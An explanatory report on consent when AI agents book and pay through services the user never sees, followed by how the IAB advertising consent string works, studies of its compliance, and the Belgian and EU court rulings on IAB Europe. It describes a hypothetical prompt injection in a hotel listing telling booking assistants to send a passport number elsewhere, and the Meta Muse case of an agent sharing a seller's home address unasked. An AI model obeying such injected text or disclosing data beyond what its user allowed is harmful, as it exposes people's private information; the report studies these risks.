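# Consent when AI agents act through services the user never sees

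## What consent requires, and what happens after a user instructs an agent

An AI agent is a program that operates other software to carry out tasks for a person, such as searching, filling in forms, sending messages and paying. Much of that software belongs to companies the person never deals with and may never have heard of. Consent means a person's informed, specific and revocable agreement to an act, or to a use of data about them. Websites and apps usually ask for it with a notice and a button when the person arrives. Someone who works through an agent usually doesn't visit the site or app themselves, so it is unclear what they have agreed to and how a company several steps away could find out.

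### The route of a hotel booking

A traveller might tell the assistant on her phone to book a hotel in Lisbon for two nights, keep the whole stay under €300, and give her passport number only to the hotel. She then puts the phone away, and twenty minutes later she has a confirmation.

The assistant is an agent. It runs on the same kind of large language model as a chatbot, but in a loop, as Sataua explained in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house* (2026). The model proposes a step, software carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next step.

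Most of these steps go through tools. A tool is a function the model can call, such as "search hotels" or "create booking". The model receives a short description of the tool and fills in its fields. Behind the tool there is usually an API (application programming interface), the set of requests that one company's software accepts from another's. An API has no screen where someone could read a notice or tick a box, and a program gets an answer if it sends a well-formed request with a valid credential.

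The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools and data. The user talks to an application called the host, which contains clients that connect it to servers, the outside programs that offer tools. *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's development kits and over 950 servers in the directory for Anthropic's own assistant. The MCP specification states that users must "explicitly consent to and understand all data access and operations". It acknowledges that the protocol cannot enforce this rule, so the duty falls on whoever builds the applications. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) adds that a typical deployment links far more parties than one user and one application.

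Here is a plausible route for the Lisbon request. Real services differ in the details.

| Hop | Data that move | Authority that moves | What the traveller sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller to assistant | The request and its two limits, on top of what the assistant already holds (name, card, passport number) | A general instruction to book | The conversation |
| Assistant to tool server | City, dates and price; later her name, e-mail address and perhaps passport number | Access to her travel account, if she connected one earlier | Perhaps a line such as "searching hotels" |
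| Tool server to booking aggregator | The same details, as an API request | The tool server's own credential with the aggregator | Nothing |
| Aggregator to the hotel's system | Name, dates, perhaps passport number | A request for a room, under the aggregator's contract with the hotel | The hotel's name on the confirmation |
| Aggregator to payment processor | Card details or a code that stands for them, and the amount | An order to charge the card | The charge, perhaps a check by her bank |
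| Processor to fraud-scoring service | Card, device, e-mail address, purchase pattern | None from her | Nothing, unless the payment fails |
| Tool server to analytics firm | The contents of each tool call | None from her | Nothing |

Any notice the user gets comes early. VentureBeat reported that when a user connects an outside app to ChatGPT, ChatGPT discloses what types of data the app's maker may receive. A notice like that covers the transfer of data to the tool server. The aggregator, the processor and the firms behind them become involved later, and no screen identifies them to the user.

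An ordinary product can add the analytics hop. PostHog, which sells usage analytics to software makers, offers a package, still in beta, that the operator of an MCP server installs once. According to PostHog's *Getting started with MCP Analytics*, the package records every tool call with its parameters and response. By default it also adds a field to compatible tools in which the agent states the user's goal, copies that field into the record, and removes it before the tool runs. So a sentence about the traveller's trip, possibly including her wish to keep her passport number private, can reach a company that has no role in her booking. The package masks known credential patterns and sensitive fields, and an operator can add code that drops more. The operator makes these choices without the traveller's involvement.

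On this route, the agent can't send the passport number directly to the hotel. It can only enter the number in the aggregator's form, so two other companies, the ones running the tool server and the aggregator, would also receive it. The agent could leave the field empty and let the traveller show her passport at the desk. If the form requires a number, the agent has to look elsewhere, go back to her, or break the instruction. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026), a test of 17 openly downloadable models acting for invented users on platforms with interests of their own, suggests that this is a typical weak point. The platform's requests for data and the user's consent rules affected the agents most, more than how the platform ranked its options.

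Outsiders can also interfere through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content that the agent will read. The agent may follow them as if they came from its user. One of the Lisbon listings might include white text on a white page instructing booking assistants to send the guest's passport number to a "verification" address. The model receives both the listing and the traveller's request as text, and has no fully reliable way to tell who wrote what.

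### Consent, authorization and intent

The traveller's consent is her agreement. Authorization is a system's separate, technical decision to allow a request. The aggregator's server makes that decision when it checks a credential and accepts the call. User intent is what she wanted done, including limits she didn't state, such as keeping the hotel within reach of the city centre.

One case shows how an agent can have authorization without consent. In September 2026 Matt Robb, a Toronto consumer technology reviewer, let Meta's new agent Muse handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Muse struck a deal, gave the buyer Robb's home address and, when the man arrived late at night, sent "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, Sataua reports. Robb knew nothing about it. He had entered the address as the pickup location, but told the Guardian that he never gave Muse permission to share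 it with buyers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026). Soon afterwards, *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) described it as unclear whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or acted on authorization it already had. The answer matters less for consent than whether Robb understood how the address would be used. A designer could reasonably treat a pickup address as something buyers need to know, but Robb did not understand it that way and nobody asked him.

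The mismatch can also take other forms. The traveller may agree to pay €280 and find that her bank declines the card. This is consent without authorization, and it is mostly an inconvenience. The agent may also book a non-refundable bunk in a twelve-bed dormitory for €60. Every system along the way accepts the request, the price is within her limit and the passport number goes only to the hotel, but the booking is still not what she wanted.

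In the interviews and survey behind *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners who use agents cared whether an action matched what they had wanted, whether they could undo it and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. The study recommends that permission systems keep what an agent may do separate from what the user asked for, and that they hold the boundaries in place when the agent changes its plan. A traveller who has never seen a permission setting is probably less likely than people who build software for a living to notice a difference between what the agent may do and what she asked for before it harms her.

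### The conditions for valid consent

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains the most detailed legal account of consent. Article 4(11) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, and Article 7 adds further conditions, including the right to withdraw consent. The regulation covers only personal data, and consent is one of several legal grounds for processing it. A hotel that needs a guest's name to fulfil a booking, for example, can usually rely on the contract instead. But the reasons for the conditions on consent have little to do with data itself, and they apply about as well to a purchase.

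Consent must be freely given, which means the person can refuse without suffering for it. Otherwise, their agreement is little evidence of what they wanted. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, gives the example of a photo-editing app in its summary *Consent under GDPR* (2026). The app requires users to accept location tracking and behavioural advertising. It needs neither to edit photos, so it must let people edit without accepting them.

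Consent has to be specific. Separate purposes require separate consents, and the EDPB regards "improving user experience" as too vague to count. Someone who agrees to any use the recipient may later find helpful is letting the recipient decide how the data is used. Because people cannot accept risks they don't know about, they must also be told beforehand what type of data is involved, what it will be used for, that they can withdraw consent, and who the controller is, meaning the party that decides why and how to use the data.

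Unambiguous consent requires a clear act of agreement, so silence, pre-ticked boxes and scrolling down a page do not count. This puts the burden on the party that wants the data, since otherwise a company could profit from designing screens that people overlook. Finally, a person may withdraw consent at any time, as easily as she gave it. The processing must then stop, although earlier processing stays lawful. Without this right, people who learned something new or changed their minds could not end a permission they had given.

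Some data requires a stricter form of consent. If the traveller asks for a wheelchair-accessible room, her request reveals something about her health, and a company that relies on consent to process it needs an express statement from her. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, said in a January 2026 report on agents that explicit consent may be hard to obtain unless people have a genuine choice, for instance to use the system without such data.

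Her one-sentence instruction to the assistant meets several of these tests fairly well. Nobody pressed her, she said what she wanted, and the clause about the passport is more specific than most people would manage. But it fails the test of information, because neither she nor the assistant could have named the aggregator, the processor or the fraud-scoring service when she spoke.

### Why agents strain the conditions

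*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) traces the difficulty to existing consent mechanisms, which it argues treat consent as a single event. A person agrees to an action, the service performs it, and the consent is used up. An agent's work does not follow this sequence. The paper came out of a three-day workshop of thirty experts in Valencia in March 2026, so it offers informed judgement more than measurement.

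The user agrees before the steps are known, and some of those steps fail. In the paper's example, an agent gives a user's address to one restaurant, the reservation falls through, and the agent moves on to another, but the first restaurant still has the address. The Lisbon case is worse because the agent may send the traveller's passport number to a hotel that turns out to be full, then book a second one. Each was "the hotel" when the agent chose it, but the traveller will stay only in the second and has no reason to know that the first exists.

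One instruction also leads to many smaller actions. ITPro's *What happens to consent when the keys are handed to machines?* gives the example of a person who asks an agent why sales have dropped. The person has approved the question, but the agent then chooses an analysis, queries a database and perhaps fetches outside market data. The ICO sees a related temptation for companies, which may define their purposes so broadly that an open-ended agent always stays within them. This would technically meet the requirement that consent be "specific" but defeat the reason for it.

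The user may be absent while the agent acts. The traveller's phone, for example, is in her pocket when the agent finds that the first hotel is full. The agent could stop and ask her, but if it asks about everything, she will soon approve requests without reading them, as Jenkins and colleagues note people already do with cookie banners. They do not settle where the threshold for asking should be.

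Permissions that are harmless one at a time can cause problems in combination. ITPro describes an agent that may read a company's customer records and write to its marketing platform. Somebody authorized each permission separately, but when the agent moves customers' data from one system to the other, it uses the data in a way the customers never agreed to. Inference can have the same effect even when no obviously sensitive data is transferred. Jenkins and colleagues mention a pet-care assistant whose delivery schedule reveals that a home is empty, and the traveller's two nights in Lisbon reveal the same thing. If she brings a friend, the friend's name passes through the same services, though the friend gave no instruction.

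*AgentSCOPE* (Ngong, Murugesan and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models 62 tasks to do for a fictional user, Emma, whose e-mail, calendar and files contained private matters that a careless agent would come across. In one task, Emma wants her manager to know she is ill, and the agent's search also turns up fertility appointments. The agents' final messages leaked something inappropriate in 24 to 40 per cent of the scenarios. Across all steps of the task, at least one inappropriate flow of information occurred in 82 to 94 per cent. Most of these flows arose because Emma's request or a tool's response contained more information than the task needed.

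The size of the gap depends partly on how the flows are judged. Simple keyword matching gave lower figures than the language model used as the judge, 53 per cent instead of 82 for GPT-5. The test also used planted sensitive data, so its rates do not estimate how often this happens to real people. The newest models tested, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, are well behind the current ones. But *AgentCIScope* (2026), a larger benchmark from October with 936 tasks and twelve agents, still found leakage, which varied a good deal between models and increased when the agents repeated their tasks.

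The intermediate figure is the worrying one for consent. Emma would find nothing wrong with the message to her manager, so she would have no reason to object.

### The comparison with a human travel agent

People have long delegated tasks without seeing how they are carried out. A client who asks a travel agent for a hotel in Lisbon does not know which wholesaler the agent calls, and nobody thinks this makes her consent defective. Two recent papers make the point in terms of rights. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that exercising an entitlement through an authorized delegate creates no new entitlement for the delegate, so the delegate needs none. *Delegation Rights* (2026) likewise treats an agent's authority as derived from the account holder and limited to what she permitted. On this view, the client consents to a result within limits and does not need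 to know the steps taken to reach it.

Much of this seems right. Consent to a task has never meant consent to each step, and human travel agents also type their clients' details into reservation systems that the clients never see. But both papers rely heavily on the bounds, and when the agent is human, most of the bounds are understood without being stated. Marcus Tommy of the security firm MALTO Cyber told ITPro that habit, training and the job itself restrain a person who has too much access, whereas an agent "has none of that". This is an overstatement, since developers do train models to be careful, but few human assistants would tell a stranger at the door that their employer was at home without checking first.

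A software agent may also get far more information than the errand requires, whereas a travel agent with a card number can only charge the card. A software agent with access to the card account can read every past transaction in under a second, Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told Sataua, and the user cannot take back what it has read, even if she later withdraws access.

The client can ask her travel agent who has her passport number. On the Lisbon route, the user may not know whom to ask, because the answer is spread across the records of several companies. (Whether the law treats a software agent like a human one is a separate question.) The ICO lists uncertainty about which company is responsible for what among the new risks that agents bring. Jenkins and colleagues point out that even someone whose job is to supervise the agent may see only the final output, while another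 company holds the logs.

A human travel agent can pass on a condition by saying it, for example that the guest will show her passport at the desk and the passport box should stay empty. Software can pass on the condition only if the request has a field for it. An ordinary booking request has a field for a passport number but none for "hotel only", so every service that handles the booking can receive the number without the condition, which remains in the traveller's conversation with her assistant. According to *Anumati* (2026), current agent protocols also leave open whether an agent may store the results it receives, combine them across users or pass them to a third agent.

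## How online advertising passes a consent choice to companies the user never sees

The traveller's condition about her passport was lost because a booking request has no field for it. Online advertising has had a field for consent choices since 2018. When someone answers a cookie banner, software turns the answer into a short piece of text, the TC String, which companies pass to one another with the person's data. Researchers have studied for years how well this works, so advertising offers better evidence on passing consent through several companies than anything yet available for agents.

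The string is part of the Transparency and Consent Framework (TCF), a voluntary standard from IAB Europe, the trade association for digital advertising. IAB Europe's *Transparency & Consent Framework* describes three groups of participants. Publishers run the websites and apps. Vendors are the advertising and measurement companies that publishers work with, and they usually have no direct contact with the user. Consent management platforms (CMPs) supply the consent banners. At the end of 2025 the framework had 953 registered vendors and 181 CMPs, according to the trade news site PPC Land (2026).

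### From the banner to the string

Suppose the traveller reads an article about Lisbon on a news site a week before she books. The site's CMP shows her a banner listing purposes and vendors. The CMP takes the vendors from the Global Vendor List, a central register that gives each company an identification number (IAB Europe, *Transparency & Consent Framework V2.0*, 2019).

The framework defines eleven purposes, five of which need her consent: storing or reading information on her device (purpose 1), building an advertising profile of her (purpose 3), using that profile to choose ads (purpose 4), and two that concern personalised content (purposes 5 and 6). For the other six, such as measuring how an ad performs, the framework also lets vendors rely on "legitimate interest", a legal ground under the GDPR that doesn't require her agreement, though she can object. This division is disputed.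 Kancherla, Santos and colleagues (2024), whose team included a legal expert, concluded in *Johnny Can't Revoke Consent Either* that purposes 2 to 9 all require consent.

The traveller taps "Accept all", and the CMP writes a string. A sample in OneTrust's *IAB TC String Encoder*, a page for developers from a large CMP, begins `CQgipwAQgipwAAcABBENCUFtAP_`. Each character stands for six binary digits (A is 0, B is 1, C is 2 and so on), and the meaning depends on the position. The field list in the software package *Encode/decode consent information with the IAB GPP Framework* makes it possible to read the sample from left to right:

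| Characters | Field | Value |
|---|---|---|
| `C` | Version of the format | 2 |
| `QgipwA` | Date created | 4 March 2026 |
| `QgipwA` | Date last updated | 4 March 2026 |
| `Ac` | CMP | Number 28, OneTrust |
| `AB` | Version of the CMP's software | 1 |
| `B` | Screen on which the user chose | 1 |
| `EN` | Language | English |
| `CU` | Version of the vendor list | 148 |
| `F` | Version of the framework's policy | 5 |
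| `tAP_` | Some settings, then the purposes | Yes to purposes 1 to 10 |

The last two characters of `tAP_` record the user's click. `P` stands for 001111 and `_` for 111111. The two zeros at the start belong to an earlier field, and each of the ten ones that follow records a "yes" to one purpose. If the user had refused those ten purposes and changed nothing else, `tAP_` would read `tAAA`.

Further on, the string has similar rows of digits for legitimate interest and for individual vendors. A vendor that relies on consent needs a 1 for the purpose and a 1 for its own number. Because purposes and vendors are recorded in separate rows, the traveller can't allow one company to build a profile while allowing another only to measure ads.

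### From the page to the auction

While the article loads, the publisher offers the empty space on the page for sale. An ad exchange sends a bid request to many possible buyers at once, and the winner's ad appears. The request describes the page and the device, and often includes an identifier for the reader. This auction, called real-time bidding, takes 200 to 500 milliseconds, according to *Is the future agentic?* (Hann, 2026), an article for the trade body IAB UK. Nobody can ask the reader anything in that time, so the bid request has to include her earlier consent choice.

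Google's *Publisher integration with the IAB Europe TCF* describes how a user's consent choice reaches Google's advertising systems. The code that requests an ad normally gets the consent string, which records the choice, from the consent management platform (CMP) and forwards it. On pages without such code, the publisher adds the string to the ad request's URL, in a parameter named `gdpr_consent`. In apps, the string is stored on the phone, where advertising partners can read it.

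Google then uses the string to decide what it may do. If the user has agreed to purposes 1, 3 and 4, and Google has a legal ground for four others, it shows a personalised ad. Without 3 and 4, the ad is non-personalised. Only "limited ads" can run if the user has not agreed to purpose 1 or Google's systems can't parse the string. When an app offers its ad space to several companies in turn, Google leaves out any that the user has declined entirely. According to Verve's *IAB TCF 2.3*, the company's ad exchange anonymises personal identifiers before passing the data on if the banner did not show a vendor to the user.

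A company that holds the data can use the string to decide who gets it, but the string doesn't force the company to do so. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), a review of research on web tracking, calls it "a fundamental design flaw" that sites make ordinary ad calls, attach opt-out flags, and rely on the recipients to discard the data. This criticism is too broad, because Google and Verve filter the data first in some cases. It still holds wherever the sender doesn't filter, because the recipient then has the data before reading the flag.

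### What the string can and cannot do

The TC String can convey the traveller's choice in a format that hundreds of companies read the same way, along with the date and the number of the CMP that collected it. A vendor that wants to respect that choice therefore has the information it needs, unlike the aggregator in the Lisbon booking.

The consent string can't show that the user understood what she was agreeing to. Its fields hold a screen number and a language, but not the wording, the look of the buttons or how long the banner was open. It also doesn't prove that she clicked anything. OneTrust's service will produce a string from whatever lists of purposes and vendors its customer submits, and the fields include no signature that a vendor could check.

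A made-up consent string can circulate easily. Aziz and Wilson (2026), in *One String to Rule Them All*, studied the Global Privacy Platform (GPP), a newer format that the advertising industry designed to combine the rules of US states and other jurisdictions, and which can also contain a TC String. They wrote an opt-out string that reflected no real user's choice, labelled it with OneTrust's number and injected it into the pages their crawler visited. Of the 147,252 web requests that had a parameter for such a string, 95 per cent carried theirs. A dishonest company could presumably invent an acceptance in much the same way.

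The consent string also cannot stop a recipient that ignores it. IAB Europe polices its members, but this happens after the data have moved. PPC Land counts 587 enforcement procedures against vendors in 2025, more than twice the number in 2024.

If the traveller changes her mind, the CMP writes a new string for later requests, but this doesn't delete the data vendors already have. Deletion therefore requires a separate request, and each recipient has to act on it. IAB Tech Lab, which maintains the industry's technical specifications, has a standard for these requests and announced a second version in 2026, as MediaPost's *IAB Tech Lab Opens Privacy Updates For Public Comment* reports.

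The string also could not record her passport condition. It can list only recipients in the register of vendors, and it has no entry for a type of data.

### Whether companies honour the choice

Early studies found problems with how websites collected consent. Matte, Bielova and Santos (2020) crawled 22,949 websites and found 1,426 that used the TCF. They tested 560 of these in depth and found potential violations on 54 per cent, including sites that stored consent before the user had chosen, according to *The TCF doesn't really A(A)ID* (Morel, Santos and colleagues, 2026). Also in 2020, Nouwens and colleagues examined the banners of the five leading CMPs and found designs that steered people towards accepting.

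Cookie notices still often steer users towards accepting. For *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility*, Clarke and Mehrnezhad (2026) tried to visit 3,000 websites from the UK in May 2026. They reached 2,061 and found a cookie notice on 1,058. A third of these notices had no direct way to refuse, and another 17 per cent had one but made the accept button more prominent.

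They also counted requests to known trackers in three separate visits to each site. The average was 43.4 without touching the notice, 218.5 after accepting and 44.5 after refusing. Refusing spares the user most of the tracking that acceptance triggers, but it hardly changes the tracking that was already happening before she answered.

Clarke and Mehrnezhad also report that 62 per cent of the 602 sites where they managed to refuse made more tracker requests after the refusal than before any choice. But that figure includes sites that made only one extra request, and the average number of requests barely differed. Some of the requests may also be lawful, since the UK exempted certain low-risk analytics from consent in February 2026. The sample covers cookie notices of every kind, so the study does not test the TCF specifically.

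Morel and colleagues tested the TCF in Android apps. They downloaded 4,482 popular apps in early 2025 and found 576 that used the framework. They used software to answer the consent banners, then checked whether each app sent the advertising ID, a number unique to each phone that advertisers use to build profiles. Of the 550 apps they could analyse, 66.2 per cent sent the ID after the software refused everything, and 66.7 per cent sent it after the software accepted everything.

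Most of these apps stored the refusal correctly, but they or the advertising code inside them sent the ID anyway. Only 15 of the 576 failed to save a refusal, and those asked again at every launch until the user said yes.

A second test, which followed the apps while the banner was open and for 20 seconds after the choice, gave somewhat different results. Of 513 apps, 55.3 per cent sent the ID before the user chose. Afterwards, 28.2 per cent sent it following a refusal and 42.3 per cent following an acceptance, so the choice had some effect. Neither test shows what the recipients did with the ID. A vendor may have read the refusal and discarded the ID, although Morel and colleagues argue that collecting it already requires consent.

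Accepting cookies on one site can also undo a refusal on another. *Intractable Cookie Crumbs* (2025) tested this on a list of 20,000 popular websites, accepting the banners on the first half and then refusing them on the second half in the same browser. Trackers on sites in the second half still received cookies set during the first half, because the same companies were tracking users on both.

Withdrawing consent works less well than refusing it. In 2024, Kancherla and colleagues accepted the consent banners on TCF websites and then withdrew consent on the 136 sites that allowed it. On 101 of these sites, at least one outside company that had received the acceptance in a web request did not receive the withdrawal that way. On 45, none of the companies that had received the acceptance did. Some may have learned of the withdrawal through another channel, which the crawler could not intercept.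 But on 68 sites, companies that had received the acceptance and not the withdrawal in web requests continued to set cookies.

The newest large measurement, by Aziz and Wilson, covers 7,896 websites visited from California in late 2025. In their first crawl, 82.7 per cent of the advertisers that the pages contacted never received a consent string in either of the two American formats. California lets companies sell data until the user objects, and nobody had objected in that crawl, so a missing string did no immediate harm. The last crawl gives stronger evidence, because the researchers placed an opt-out string on every page. They looked at the 20 busiest advertisers among those that received the string in at least 1 per cent of their requests. Half of those 20 received it in less than a tenth of their requests. Some may have contracts that allow them to handle the data anyway, but such contracts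 are private.

ITPro reported that 56 per cent of sites in Europe kept tracking users who had refused, up from 52 per cent before June 2026, when Google switched off a setting that businesses used to keep visitor data from its advertising network. The figures seem to come from Privado, a privacy software company whose head is interviewed alongside them, and ITPro doesn't explain how they were produced. If the figures are right, they illustrate how many sites a change by one company can affect.

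### Versions 2.3 and 2.4

IAB Europe has revised the framework several times, partly in response to Belgian and EU rulings. Version 2.3, which applies to every string created since 1 March 2026, fixes an ambiguity about which companies appeared on the banner. According to IAB Europe's *All You Need to Know About the Transition to TCF v2.3* (2025), a vendor relying on legitimate interest could find a 0 beside its number and not know whether the user had objected or had never been shown the company. The difference matters because users can't object to the framework's "special purposes", such as preventing fraud, but a vendor may pursue them only if the banner listed that vendor.

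Every new consent string must now list the vendors disclosed to the user. In OneTrust's sample, the last segment, `IAEPcAAA`, lists vendors 1 to 4 and 6 to 8. From the string, vendor 5 can see that the user was never told about it, and vendor 3 can see that it was on the banner but has no consent recorded. Strings from before March remain valid until users renew or change their choices.

This makes the string slightly better evidence that consent was informed, as the law requires. The evidence is still weak, because a 1 means only that the company's name appeared somewhere in the banner, possibly in a list of several hundred that few people open.

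IAB Europe and IAB Tech Lab opened version 2.4 for comment on 29 May 2026. According to PPC Land, publishers must tell logged-in users when a choice made on one device will apply on others, and must be open about how they handle conflicting choices, for instance when someone accepted on a tablet and later refused on a laptop. Banners must also explain why some listed techniques have no switch of their own. Version 2.4 renames "Actively scan device characteristics for identification" to "Identify devices based on information actively requested", which is arguably no easier to understand. The privacy-software company CookieScript lists 23 October 2026 as the date for CMPs to comply, and PPC Land gives mid-February 2027 for apps. Both versions improve what the user is told or what the vendor can read, but under either one the string has no effect on a vendor that doesn't read it.

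### Advertising bought and sold by agents

The industry now wants AI agents to do part of the buying and selling of ads. Buyer agents would work for advertisers and seller agents for publishers, so neither would act for the person who sees the ad. Hann reports that since March 2026, IAB Tech Lab has grouped its standards for these agents as AAMP, which includes a public registry of agents.

Each hop to an outside service adds 50 to 100 milliseconds, and an agent that consulted several would miss the auction. The Agentic Real Time Framework (ARTF) therefore packages agents to run inside the ad platform's infrastructure. It defines seven actions they may take there, such as activating a deal or adjusting a price floor. A companion standard, Agentic Audiences, lets systems exchange audience information as embeddings, which are lists of 256 to 1,024 numbers, instead of text.

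Hann lists the TCF and GPP among the existing consent standards that the new ones extend, but does not describe how an agent would receive a consent string or what it must do if the user has refused. Running agents inside the platform could help, because the publisher controls which agents take part and what data they can reach. The platform could check the string first and give the agent no data if the user had refused. This would answer the complaint that senders attach a flag and can only hope that recipients obey it.

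Embeddings could make consent harder to track, because a recipient can't tell from several hundred numbers which of the traveller's data went into them or which purposes she had allowed. The recipient would have to rely entirely on a consent string sent with the message. In March 2026 the standards were still at an early stage and few systems were in live use. Hann advised companies to study the standards before adopting them widely.

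## What regulators and courts ruled about the advertising consent system

IAB Europe writes the rules of the TCF, but it doesn't show anyone a banner, create consent strings or take part in the auctions. From 2019 on, people in Belgium, Ireland, Poland and the Netherlands complained about the framework to their data protection authorities. The Belgian authority took the lead because IAB Europe has its office in Brussels. The main dispute since then has been whether an organisation that only sets the rules is responsible for the personal data that other companies handle under them. The answer matters because the TCF is widely used. Hogan Lovells' *EU digital advertising* puts its share of real-time bidding at up to 80 per cent.

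### The Belgian decision of 2022

On 2 February 2022, the Belgian Data Protection Authority held IAB Europe responsible and fined it €250,000. Its *The BE DPA to restore order to the online advertising industry* (2022) summarises the breaches. IAB Europe had no legal ground for processing the TC String, and the banners told users too little. IAB Europe also did too little to ensure that strings recorded real choices. It had neglected duties that the GDPR imposes on organisations handling data on a large scale, such as appointing a data protection officer and assessing risks in advance. The other national authorities concerned approved the decision.

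The authority ordered IAB Europe to find a legal ground for the string, protect strings against tampering, vet participating companies strictly and stop CMPs from ticking consent by default. Vendors could no longer rely on legitimate interest. IAB Europe had two months to submit an action plan and, once the authority approved it, six months to carry it out. It would owe €5,000 for each day of delay.

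The authority did not order IAB Europe to delete the existing strings, because CMPs had stored them on users' devices, where IAB Europe had no technical control over them. It left the clean-up to CMPs and publishers.

### Why the TC String is personal data

IAB Europe appealed to the Market Court, the section of the Court of Appeal of Brussels (2025) that reviews the authority's decisions. It argued, among other things, that the string was not personal data in its hands because it could not trace a string back to anyone. This argument has some merit, since the string has no field for a name or a device, and people who tap "Accept all" on the same banner on the same day can end up with identical strings.

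In September 2022 the Market Court found that the authority had not investigated this point properly, and it referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which interprets EU law for national courts. In March 2024 that court ruled in *Case C-604/22, IAB Europe* that a string is personal data if someone can link it, by reasonable means, to an identifier such as the IP address of the user's device. The string records one user's choices, so it is information about a person. Anyone who combines it with the IP address can identify that person, or at least build a profile of them.

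The Court considered it irrelevant that IAB Europe never sees the IP addresses. It added that the framework's members apparently had to give IAB Europe, on request, the information it would need to identify users. The Market Court checked the framework's policies and found two such rules. CMPs must give IAB Europe access to their consent records, and vendors must supply whatever IAB Europe reasonably requests to verify that they comply.

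### Why IAB Europe is a joint controller, and where its responsibility stops

Joint controllers decide together why and how to use personal data. IAB Europe said it only offered the industry a standard. The Court of Justice asked what IAB Europe stood to gain from the standard and how much the standard prescribed.

The TCF exists to bring ad auctions into line with the GDPR so that companies can keep buying and selling advertising space, which is in IAB Europe's own interest as the industry's association. The framework also sets out how CMPs record a choice, what the string contains, and how companies store and share it. IAB Europe can suspend a member that breaks these rules, and that member can no longer rely on the framework to show that it complies with the GDPR. A body like this doesn't need access to the data to be a joint controller. In the official English wording, reproduced in FRA's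 *CJEU Case C-604/22 / Judgment* (2024), it is a joint controller where it "exerts influence over the personal data processing at issue, for its own purposes".

LexBlog's *EU Court of Justice confirms earlier case law on broad interpretation* (2024) describes this as an extensive reading of joint control, but notes that joint controllers need not bear equal responsibility. The Market Court nevertheless treated IAB Europe and its members as equally responsible, partly because nobody had produced an agreement dividing the duties between them.

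The Court of Justice then limited IAB Europe's responsibility, because an organisation is a controller only for the data-handling operations whose purposes and means it helps to determine. The court had taken the same approach in 2019 to Fashion ID, an online clothes shop that put Facebook's "Like" button on its website. The shop shared responsibility for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with it afterwards. By the same reasoning, if the traveller accepts profiling on a news site, IAB Europe shares responsibility for recording and passing on her "yes", but not for the profile that a vendor then builds.

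The Belgian authority had gone further, arguing that because the TCF served the auctions, IAB Europe's decisions about the string and the vendors' decisions about users' data should be considered together. The Market Court rejected this argument in May 2025 on fairly narrow grounds. The authority had contradicted itself, since another passage of its decision denied that IAB Europe was a controller for OpenRTB, the protocol on which the auctions run. The complainants had also limited their case to the TCF, and no document in the file showed that IAB Europe had any influence over the auction data.

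The Court of Justice held only that the standard-setter's responsibility does not extend "automatically" to later processing. It would extend there if the evidence showed that the standard-setter also influenced the purposes and means of that processing.

### Two accounts of the 2025 judgment

On 14 May 2025, the Market Court annulled the authority's decision because of procedural defects, but it then decided the case itself, found most of the same breaches and confirmed the fine.

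Both sides announced a success the same day. The Belgian Data Protection Authority's *The Market Court rules in the IAB Europe case* (2025) reports that the court endorsed the authority's reasoning and annulled the decision only on procedural grounds, though it mentions that the authority lost on OpenRTB. IAB Europe (2025) welcomed a ruling that "confirms" its "limited role". It said that the court had annulled the decision and upheld only the finding that IAB Europe is a joint controller for the creation and use of strings. It did not mention the fine or the breaches.

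The authority's account of the outcome is closer to the text of the ruling. The Market Court declared IAB Europe's objections on the substance unfounded with one exception, listed the GDPR articles IAB Europe had infringed, and ordered it to pay costs because it had largely lost. But the exception was the part IAB Europe had feared most. According to AdExchanger's *The legality of RTB in Europe has been settled*, IAB Europe's chief executive, Townsend Feehan, called responsibility for the strings alone "manageable from a liability perspective".

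They also disagree about whether the court upheld the authority's 2022 finding that neither consent nor legitimate interest, as the TCF then provided for them, gave vendors a valid ground for using people's data. The judgment leaves this unclear. SCL's *Belgian Market Court confirms limited role of IAB Europe in the TCF* (2025) reports IAB Europe's position that the court overturned this finding when it rejected IAB Europe's wider responsibility. The court's reasoning about legal grounds gives this some support, because it deals only with the string. However, the final ruling adopts the authority's list of breaches apart from the OpenRTB point, and that list includes the invalid grounds.

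Johnny Ryan of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who led the campaign against the framework, read the judgment more broadly. He said it showed that the consent system "deceives hundreds of millions of Europeans". Engadget went further with the headline *Appeals court confirms that tracking-based online advertising is illegal in Europe*. The judgment doesn't support that headline, because it concerns IAB Europe's conduct and the court did not rule on any vendor's advertising. It also covers only old versions of the framework, and the law firm DLA Piper considers that version 2.2, released in 2023, had already fixed many of the points the court criticised.

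### The corrective measures since 2023

The authority had approved IAB Europe's action plan in January 2023, more than a year before the Court of Justice ruled. IAB Europe appealed again, and the authority suspended the deadline. On 7 January 2026 the Market Court annulled the approval. As IAB Europe (2026) announced two days later, several measures in the plan assumed that IAB Europe was also responsible for what vendors did with the data, a view the court had since rejected. The authority had also approved the plan without first hearing IAB Europe. The complainants argued that they too should have taken part, but the court dismissed their appeal.

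The authority must now make a new, narrower decision, which it appears not to have done by early December 2026. The fine therefore stands, but seven years after the first complaints, IAB Europe has no approved corrective plan.

PPC Land's *Belgian court hands IAB Europe a major TCF win* reports that IAB Europe voluntarily included several of the changes in version 2.2. Vendors now need consent to personalise ads or content, plainer descriptions replaced the legal text, and CMPs have to make it easier to withdraw consent. AdExchanger reports that IAB Europe also planned to add itself to the list of companies for which the banner asks consent. This might supply the missing legal ground.

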